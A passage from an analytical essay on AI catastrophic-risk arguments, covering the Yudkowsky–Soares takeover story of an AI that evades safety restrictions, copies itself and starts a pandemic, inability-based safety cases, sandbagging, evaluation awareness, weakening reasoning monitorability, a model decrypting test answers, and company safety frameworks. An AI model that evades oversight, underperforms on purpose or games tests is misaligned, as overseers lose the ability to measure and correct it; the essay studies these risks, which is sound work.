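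Another problem with naming a scenario is that critics respond to that scenario alone. Nielsen's 2025 talk starts with a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent AI to design a deadly virus. A skeptic can answer that developers will train the AI to refuse, that such a virus may be impossible, or that nobody really wants to end the world. Nielsen has a reply to each. To the last, he cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. But even if the skeptic won every exchange, they would have shown little about routes to catastrophe that don't involve a virus.

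Suppose a beginner has to explain how Magnus Carlsen would beat him at chess, and suggests a trap involving the queen. A friend shows him how to escape it. The beginner will still lose, because Carlsen would not use a beginner's plan.

Some rebuttals do apply more widely. If the friend could prove that the beginner's position was a guaranteed draw and teach him how to hold it, it wouldn't matter what Carlsen had planned. Similarly, catching a hostile AI before it could copy itself to other computers would block many different plans, whereas checking orders for synthetic DNA would hinder only those that involve creating a virus.

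### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book combines the general argument with a specific story. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, its three parts cover why superintelligent AI would be dangerous, how it might kill everyone and what to do about it.

The general argument begins with how developers make AI. They use a training process that adjusts billions of numbers nobody fully understands, rather than writing a model's behavior line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, and that these will probably not be the goals its developers intended. They compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The online resources for Chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* give "We'd Lose" as the chapter's title.

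The story takes up three chapters. An AI called Sable gets around its safety restrictions, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then makes itself far more intelligent, invents microscopic factories that can copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

Several reviewers thought the story and the book's many parables took the place of evidence. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the argument urgent but "not well developed". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the blog of the AI company Mechanize, says the book relies on vague theory illustrated with analogies. As its title suggests, the essay also raises the problem of testing such a claim.

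People can test parts of the argument separately. Contests can show whether AI outperforms people, and experiments like Palisade's can show whether it finds routes that its testers hadn't considered. Researchers can look for signs of unwanted goals, and security teams can attack their own defenses. The conclusion is much harder to test, since nobody would be left to record the result if it were right. The argument is therefore open to evidence only if its supporters say in advance which results would make them less worried.

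Collier, in *More Was Possible*, calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Their book uses the fact that developers don't design modern AI by hand as a reason to expect strange goals. But in 2006 Yudkowsky expected developers to design AI by hand, and he reached the same conclusion because he thought an AI's values would change as it rapidly improved itself. More than one reason can support a conclusion, but a fact can't be strong evidence for it if the opposite fact would have led to the same conclusion.

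Collier also objects to the claim that humanity gets only one real chance to make a superintelligence safe. She thinks the claim depends on AI leaping suddenly from below human ability to far above it, and says the book barely mentions such a leap, let alone defends it. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from earlier systems. Yudkowsky responded that his arguments don't depend on a sudden leap.

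Kraus objects to how little people do in the story. Sable's developers carry out no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI rules, and nobody suspects that an AI started the plague. Better security at the company or the laboratories could have stopped Sable at several points. This objection is more serious than one about a particular laboratory, which Yudkowsky and Soares could avoid by writing a story in which Sable doesn't need that laboratory. Almost any takeover story depends on people missing the warning signs or failing to act on them.

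### What AI has shown by December 2026

At the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the pattern of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in a language that computers can check. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

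This strongly supports the premise about capability, at least in mathematics, and shows how a system can find a route that nobody could have named. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, and someone who predicted in 2025 that AI would soon find one could have been right without knowing any of its steps. Anyone who dismissed the argument because they thought AI would never outperform the best human experts now needs a different reason.

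But mathematics suits AI unusually well. It needs no laboratory, and no opponent is trying to stop the proof. A program can check each step, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Someone trying to seize power faces unknown facts, slow experiments and people who resist, and a single failed attempt may give the plan away. In the calculation at the start of this section, that risk of exposure alone reduced the chance of success from 99 percent to 9 percent.

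The proof also isn't evidence about whether an AI's goals would conflict with ours, since Alpöge wanted the proof too. Kraus had thought it implausible that a system with Sable's abilities would appear in a world without safety testing or regulation. When a real system matched Sable at mathematics, developers were already testing their models and Europe had its AI Act. But the proof didn't test whether those precautions would stop a hostile system.

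### Choosing a defense

If a system is highly capable and has many possible actions, the argument shows that danger is possible. If its goals also conflict with ours and our defenses have gaps it can find, danger is likely. But the argument doesn't specify how the harm would happen, so a company can't use it to decide whether to spend its money on stronger passwords, safer laboratories or better monitoring.

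The most direct response to this argument is not to build the system. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop research that could lead to superintelligence. They would also make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

Collier points out that these proposals depend on more specific beliefs. One is that the danger will come from a single AI that other systems can't watch or resist. Someone who expects several AIs to become dangerous over years has more reason to invest in catching them early and in using some of them to guard against others.

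The story is more useful for choosing safeguards because it describes particular failures. Kraus uses it to suggest protecting the files that make up a model, tightening security at laboratories and taking it seriously when an AI starts to reason in a language its developers can't read. A company that made only these changes would still be vulnerable to plans that Sable didn't use. Monitoring what an AI writes and does should help against more of these plans, because most require the AI to send messages or operate other computers.

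## The argument that a system is not capable of the harm

A weak enough system can be safe even if no one has listed the routes to harm, just as a very capable system can be dangerous even if no one has named a route. To make an inability argument, one identifies something every route to the harm requires and shows that the system lacks it. Chemical and nuclear engineers argued this way for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI.

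### Bounding the hazard

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture in 1977 called "What you don't have, can't leak". Three years earlier, a cloud of cyclohexane had exploded at a plant in Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. Companies usually responded to such accidents by adding alarms, valves and procedures. Kletz asked why they kept so much dangerous material. Under his approach, which engineers call inherent safety, a plant uses less of a dangerous substance, replaces it with a safer one, or makes it less hazardous, for example by diluting it or lowering its temperature.

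Kletz often cited the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where a pesticide plant leaked tens of tonnes of methyl isocyanate and thousands of people died. The plant made this chemical only to turn it into something else, so storing it was convenient but not essential.

Inherent safety gives the most secure kind of inability argument because it rests on the conservation of matter. A shed that holds 50 pounds of chlorine can't release 51, whatever breaks. But the argument still depends on knowing what is in the shed and what it can turn into. Many waterworks, for example, have replaced chlorine gas with bleach, so they no longer have a gas tank that could rupture. But if a driver pumps acid into the bleach tank by mistake, the mixture gives off chlorine, though the amount of bleach limits how much.

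In the 1950s and 1960s, American regulators judged a proposed reactor by its "maximum credible accident", the worst one they thought could realistically happen. Typically, they assumed that the largest cooling pipe broke and the fuel released much of its radioactivity, but the containment building held. If people living nearby would be safe in that accident, nobody had to examine every lesser one.

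WASH-740, the 1957 study that the Reactor Safety Study was meant to replace, went beyond that limit. In its worst case, half of the fission products in the core escaped into the air about 30 miles from a large city. This bound was based on the amount of radioactive material in the core and on assumptions about the weather and the share that escaped, whereas the maximum credible accident was based on the judgment that the building would hold. In the mid-1960s, when companies were ordering much larger reactors, regulators realized that a melted core might break through the containment. Their decision to leave out the worst accident had therefore been a judgment about which scenarios were credible.

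### The same argument about AI

Developers can't measure a model's abilities directly, so they have to infer them from tests. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like showing that the robber is an infant who can't walk. If the robber is an adult in jail, the diamond may still be safe, but only because of the jail, and the paper calls this a control argument. An inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the model and removes every restriction.

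To make such an argument, they write, a developer has to establish six things:

1. A red team has identified the strategies that people or AI systems could use to cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that a model must be able to do if it can carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training, for example on demonstrations of how to do them.
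4. Fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will still fail later, as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people or AI systems that might cause the harm.

Developers need proxy tasks because they can't safely ask a model to help build a real biological weapon. They might instead give it questions about the steps involved and see whether it gets more than half of them right.

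The first and last conditions are about scenarios. The argument therefore depends on a list, even though its conclusion is about capability.

### From a risk to a test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument about cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim down until each part is specific enough to test.

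| Step | Example from the template | What the developer must also show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The model helps a technical non-expert attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would | No important risk model is missing |
| Proxy task | Puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters | Anyone who can't solve the puzzles can't carry out the attack |
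| Test | The model attempts the puzzles, alone or with human help | The test setups cover the ways an attacker would use the model |
| Result | The score stays below the apprentice's level | The testers drew out the model's full ability |

A risk model here combines an attacker, a method and a target. Testers have to measure the apprentice's level, ideally by having real non-experts and apprentices try the puzzles with only an internet search to help them. Suppose non-experts solve 10 percent of the puzzles and apprentices solve 40 percent. If non-experts with the model solve 15 percent, the result supports the claim that the model can't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level. If they solve 45 percent, the argument fails.

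The developer then reasons upward through the table. A low score on the puzzles is evidence that the model can't help a non-expert attack real infrastructure, which makes the risk in this risk model acceptable. If the risk in every other risk model is acceptable too, so is the risk from known kinds of attack.

Goemans and colleagues admit that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest adding probabilities. If a developer is 90 percent sure of each of the four conditions in the last column, given that the ones above it hold, the probability that all four hold is about 66 percent. If any of them fails, the test no longer shows that the model is safe.

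### Where the scenarios come back

If a developer leaves out a route to the harm, nobody tests the abilities that route requires. A model could fail every puzzle about finding software weaknesses and still be very good at writing emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. Some omissions are hard to avoid because governments keep certain methods of attack secret. Others may suit the developer, since a company that wants to release a model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly.

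Goemans and colleagues try to limit the problem by starting with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This is sensible as long as what is easy for people is also easy for AI. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new models with solving two open problems in black hole physics, while biologists who worked with Mythos 5.2 found that it often couldn't tell a new idea from a minor variation on an old one. A model with such uneven abilities could fail to help with an easy attack but help with a harder one.

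The template puts attacks of a kind nobody has seen before into a second category, called "novel" attacks. The two categories cover every attack by definition, but only because the second contains whatever the developer has failed to imagine, so nobody can write a proxy task for that category. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose that the developer watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary.

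That is a reasonable precaution, but it no longer shows that the model is incapable of the harm. An attack could also cause damage before the developer reacts, and withdrawing a successful product is expensive. If the developer has let people download the model, it can't withdraw it. Goemans and colleagues call this uncertainty about completeness perhaps the central difficulty for AI safety cases.

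A general bound on a system's capabilities would remove the need to list failure scenarios. Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2, a 2019 language model that they consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It was so weak at every relevant skill that nobody needed to work out which skills a plot to cause one would require.

Basing a general bound on a single missing skill is much harder. Rasmussen's team could say that any large release of radioactivity required melted fuel, because nothing outside the reactor could supply a substitute. But a model's users can supply the skills it lacks. If a plot requires five skills and a group has four, a model that is excellent at only the fifth is enough to make the plot possible. The developer therefore has to show that the model together with its likely users can't cause the harm. A bound on the model alone is sufficient only if the model has nothing useful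 to add.

### Did the testers see everything the model can do?

A model that can answer a question correctly may still answer it poorly if the tester words it badly. The same model often does much better with a web browser, a program that lets it work in steps, or further training on the task. Goemans and colleagues say testers who want to rule out that a model could help sophisticated attackers should keep trying such improvements until the gains become small. Even then, a foreign intelligence service might get more out of the model with better training data, such as a private collection of software flaws.

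Fine-tuning is the main safeguard against missing a hidden ability. If testers train a model on many demonstrations of a task and it still can't do the task, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the skill. But Clymer and colleagues point out that there may be too few demonstrations, or that the model might be able to do the task in a different way from the one it was shown. They think researchers don't yet have a good understanding of when fine-tuning reveals what a model can do.

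Testers can also give the model too few resources to show what it can do. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, looks at a test in which people and the model both designed RNA sequences. The model had two hours of computer time and one million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. The reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times more resources. They recommend that Anthropic repeat the test with more computing power and publish how the score changes. If the score keeps rising, the original test understated the model's ability.

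#### Models that recognize a test

A model could also do badly on a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. By the end of 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that models could sometimes do it when prompted to. The law firm CMS's summary of AISI's results, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), reported no evidence yet of models doing it spontaneously.

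To underperform only when it matters, a model has to recognize that it is being tested, and recent models often suspect this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Earlier that year, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, the group saw so much awareness of testing that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

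A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a much bigger problem for tests of behavior than for tests of ability. A model that acts well because it suspects a test may act badly elsewhere. But if it solves a hard puzzle, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it suspected a test. Only a low score is in doubt, and only if the model had some reason to hold back. Awareness can even raise scores. On a test of web research, Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers online and decrypt the test's data instead of doing the research.

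Inability arguments depend entirely on low scores. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test would reveal that ability 95 percent of the time if the model didn't hold back. After a low score, the chance falls to about 1 percent. But if a model with the ability would hold back half the time, a low score lowers the chance only to about 12 percent. Nobody knows the real rate, and the evidence so far doesn't suggest that it is anywhere near half. But a tester who wants to claim a very small risk has to show that the rate is close to zero.

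Testers can look for signs that a model is holding back in the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this check is getting weaker. AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening faster than the team had expected. Fine-tuning doesn't rely on the model's reasoning, so it becomes more important as a check.

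#### Better tools later

Even a perfect test only measures what the model can do with the tools available at the time. People who use a model keep finding better ways to prompt it, connect it to other software and run several copies together. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for this. Testers give the model easier versions of the dangerous task and see which ones it can do. A new tool is unlikely to make the model dangerous if it can't do even the simplest version, but might if it fails only the hardest version.

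### A trial with 153 novices

Most tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon use written questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead tested people in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet. The 77 in the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

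The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Hong and colleagues used a virus that carries a fluorescent protein. Participants received a goal but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

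| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All three core tasks, as forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Five people completed the core tasks without AI and four with it. These numbers are so small that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

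Other results suggest AI helped a little. The difference in growing cells could be due to chance, but it was larger among people who attended nearly every session. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

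The trial also tests the proxy tasks. Models were already beating experts on written biology tests, yet they often gave the participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A developer who relied on the written tests would have overestimated how much the models helped novices. This error is on the safe side for an inability argument, because a model that fails a test easier than the real task will probably fail the real task too. But once a model passes the written tests, they no longer support the argument, and the developer needs slow and expensive evidence like this trial.

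Experts were also wrong about which tasks would be hard. They expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The DNA and virus tasks were harder than expected. This is a problem for the advice to test the easiest attacks first, since even specialists may not know which attacks are easiest.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than a real plot. But 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and a determined attacker might use the models better. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models during the eight-week trial.

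### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon.

The inability argument for known weapons has already failed. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave help with such weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, even though it had not shown that the model was dangerous (*System card*, 2025).

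The argument still holds for new weapons, but Anthropic is less confident in it than before. Anthropic described its judgment on Claude Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models, and it again expressed some uncertainty in the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 22, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold.

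Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited only loosely relevant research and overestimated how new its ideas were.

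This is a better inability argument than one based on a few specific attacks. Good scientific judgment is useful for developing nearly any new weapon, so a model that lacks it is limited on many routes to a weapon, including some that nobody at Anthropic has thought of. But a team with good judgment could make up for the model's lack of it, and a single improvement in training could remove the weakness.

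Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what result would have changed it. If nobody decides that in advance, the company can conclude after each modest rise in the numbers that they are still too low to change the verdict. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges in its discussion of misaligned AI that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

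The evidence also comes from few people. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed that it was probably below CB-2, but noted that the judgment may have depended on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing its help with chemical weapons. They were more worried that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check. Anthropic does use an independent check for AI research. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days before its release. The tests covered how much the model might speed up AI development, but not biology.

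### Why inability arguments expire

A fifty-pound supply of chlorine will not grow by next year, but a model's successor will probably be more capable, and even the same model may become more useful as people build tools for it.

Suppose a dangerous project would take a skilled person 64 hours, and a company's best model can only manage projects that take 8. The length of project it can manage must double three times to reach the danger level. If it doubles every four months, the argument that the model is not capable of the harm holds for a year. If users then find a tool that provides one of those doublings, the argument holds for eight months. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues, which ended in August 2025 and appeared in February 2026, would take up much of that time.

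Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially very strong evidence, but weak evidence for advanced systems. They expect an AI that could do half of the world's mental work, measured by economic value, to also have some of the dangerous abilities on their list. Useful and harmful tasks often require the same skills. For example, a company that sells a model to find and fix software flaws can't easily argue that the model couldn't find them for an attacker.

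When developers can no longer argue that a system is incapable of the harm, they have to rely on safeguards, as Anthropic now does for known weapons. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology filters and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. The developer then has to show that people can't get past the filters or misuse the application process.

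*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that this kind of argument will eventually fail too. To show that a safeguard works, testers must show that they can attack it at least as well as the system could, which is hard to do once the system matches human experts. Developers would then have to argue that the system could cause the harm but reliably won't. That argument depends on tests of behavior, the evidence that is weakened most when a model suspects it is being tested.

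## How AI safety documents and laws combine the two

If a developer can no longer show that its model is incapable of every serious harm, it can still use its tests for the routes to harm they cover and argue separately about the rest. Most working documents on AI safety combine the two styles in this way. Laws also combine them, often by using a measure of size to decide who must list failure scenarios.

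### Hazards first

In ordinary safety engineering, engineers first list the hazards, then estimate and reduce the risk from each, and then write an argument that addresses them one by one. An inability argument may be enough to address some of the hazards. AI developers have sometimes skipped the list and started with the inability argument.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. According to that case, a scheming AI could cause severe harm only if it had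 both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and Gemini 2.5 lacked at least one of these.

Barrett and colleagues were surprised that nobody had shown that every route to harm requires these two abilities. An agent that acts faster than its overseers can respond has no need to hide. An agent might also find a harmful configuration by trying huge numbers of them, without understanding its situation. The case also assumed Google's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues therefore think the case was arguably a control argument, which depends on restrictions around the AI.

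Their wider case for RobotCorp starts from the harm. It allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that three months' use of the agent causes a death, an injury to more than one person or a loss of over $10 million. Half of this allowance covers harm from human malice, and the rest is divided equally between the AI's mistakes and its scheming, so scheming gets 1 in 40,000. The team then splits the scheming risk into harmful code that ends up in the robots and direct damage to RobotCorp's own computer systems.

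For the code route, the team combines the inability argument with checks on the code and physical limits on the robots that no software can override. The physical limits still work even if the agent is stealthier than the tests suggested. Because these defenses made the inability argument much less important, the team expects to drop it from future versions.

The numbers are weaker than the structure. Nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 limit, and the draft assigns the entire 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming to the code route, leaving nothing for the other route. When the team compared their list with British government guidance on disloyal employees, they found that they had left out an AI that manipulates the staff or teaches a malicious employee new skills. They ended up changing the decision so that RobotCorp would decide only whether to pay for the missing controls and tests, and would decide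 later whether to use the agent.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* combines the two styles. Its argument about misaligned AI contains eight claims. The first is a capability claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Others concern how likely the models are to have harmful goals and whether safeguards would limit the damage. The report also assesses specific pathways to harm. The seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient," is needed because a reader could otherwise accept every pathway assessment and still wonder about a pathway that nobody had assessed.

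### A safety case for two hazards

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. They mainly object that AI developers tend to write the case for a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no sufficiently serious problems. Airliners are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are just one part of the argument for their safety. Feakins and colleagues think an AI safety case should likewise cover earlier choices, such as what data to train the model on, and continue after release until the developer retires the model.

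Feakins and colleagues also object to unclear definitions of hazards. Some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Suppose a developer has accidentally given a model slightly the wrong goal. Feakins and colleagues ask whether this becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions in damage, or only when the model is superintelligent and scheming, and who decides. If a hazard is any potential source of harm, the developer lists the wrong goal immediately and considers the size of the possible harm separately.

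To show what they want instead, they sketch a case whose top-level goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers two hazardous events. In one, the model has capabilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterward, with evidence for each stage.

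Their example of reducing the weapons risk goes through three steps:

1. The model learned about these weapons from its training data. The data set is too large for developers to remove all such material.
2. Developers use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly.
3. They then train it to reason about safety rules before answering, which reduces the remaining risk.

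A named person or organization then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including any side effects of the remedies. For example, training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

Deceptive alignment is harder to fit into this format. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the training from the third step reduced scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. They suggest that the developer might accept the remainder. But at a rate of 1 percent, a million similar tasks would still produce 10,000 cases of scheming. A model that recognizes tests could also behave worse outside them, so the developer may be accepting a higher rate than the one measured.

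The sketch covers only two of many possible hazards, and its evidence comes from published research on various systems. It would support its top-level goal only if somebody also dealt with the other hazards. Feakins and colleagues say it is currently unclear which hazards developers should include. Their method makes the completeness problem easy to see but doesn't solve it.

It also has trouble with extreme harms. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, and human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a tiny chance of it is an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues turn to the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This doesn't obviously help, because no finite cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm. Someone still has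 to cap the severity or choose an acceptable probability.

### Three company frameworks

Companies also publish general policies, called frontier safety frameworks, on how they will handle catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies twelve such policies and lists capability thresholds first among the components they share. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards.

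A company has to decide which abilities to measure before it can set thresholds, so a list comes first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules for what goes on the list. According to The Decoder, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It counts as plausible only if there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm, so a bare argument that a very capable system would find some way to do harm is not enough. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

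OpenAI puts some less well understood dangers, such as AI that copies itself or underperforms on tests, into separate "Research Categories" while it develops ways to study them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the 2025 version of the framework downgraded or excluded key risks, including persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked under the 2023 version. OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company's practices align with Californian and European law, and it has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company's documents can thus cover a danger that fails its own criteria for inclusion, because a regulator has listed it.

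Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels". The company has added what it calls "systematic risk identification" (Google DeepMind, 2025) and explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. Version 3.0 described most of the levels as only one component of its criteria for accepting risk. It set no such criteria for misalignment because those levels were exploratory. Version 3.1 added a second set of levels and merged misalignment with the automation of AI research. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but says it still relies on the company's own judgment.

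Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed triggers. Its earlier policy required a specified level of protection for any model that crossed a capability threshold, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't provide that protection. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if competitors don't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, centers on a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review. It keeps capability thresholds, and the August report describes changes to those for automated AI research and novel weapons.

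| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What puts a risk on the list | Five criteria, including an identifiable causal pathway | A capability that could cause severe harm without further safeguards | Threat models assessed in Risk Reports |
| What triggers action | "High" or "Critical" capability | Critical capability levels, with a judgment about acceptable risk | Capability thresholds, with an overall risk assessment |
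| How it handles less familiar risks | Research Categories | Systematic risk identification and exploratory levels | A claim that threat modeling is sufficient, with outside review |

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover finding, analyzing and reducing risks, and governing that process. A framework gets 0 percent for any practice it doesn't mention, and a lower score for saying a company "may" do something than for saying it "will".

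Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54 percent, which means much of the gap comes from practices that at least one company had already promised to follow.

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0 percent on looking for risks that weren't already on their lists, and none scored more than 10 percent. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed to having a team look for new categories of risk, but it didn't keep that commitment in the 2025 version. Meta did better at adding risks that come to light after release, but its process starts only when a model can carry out an entire threat scenario, so a model that made one difficult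 step easy wouldn't trigger it.

Most companies gave little detail about the scenarios behind their thresholds, but Meta published examples for each catastrophe it wanted to prevent, and xAI described five steps by which AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. None of the twelve companies stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

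These scores measure written promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. A company could also score well with thresholds that are too high to catch anything dangerous. The ranking partly reflects the decision to look only at frameworks. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but in another assessment, AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write its third-ranked framework. They also scored Anthropic and Google DeepMind on frameworks that have since been replaced.

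### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act starts with scale, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Like the tonnage thresholds in the chemical safety law Seveso III, this number is easy to measure but is little help in predicting what will go wrong, so both laws then require a list of failure scenarios.

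Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. The code's safety chapter specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. For each risk they identify, they must develop scenarios and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. To decide whether the risk is acceptable, they must define tiers based on what the model can do, and they may add risk estimates to those tiers. The code thus requires the scenarios and the search for other risks that most company frameworks lacked, but capability remains the main measure for the final decision.

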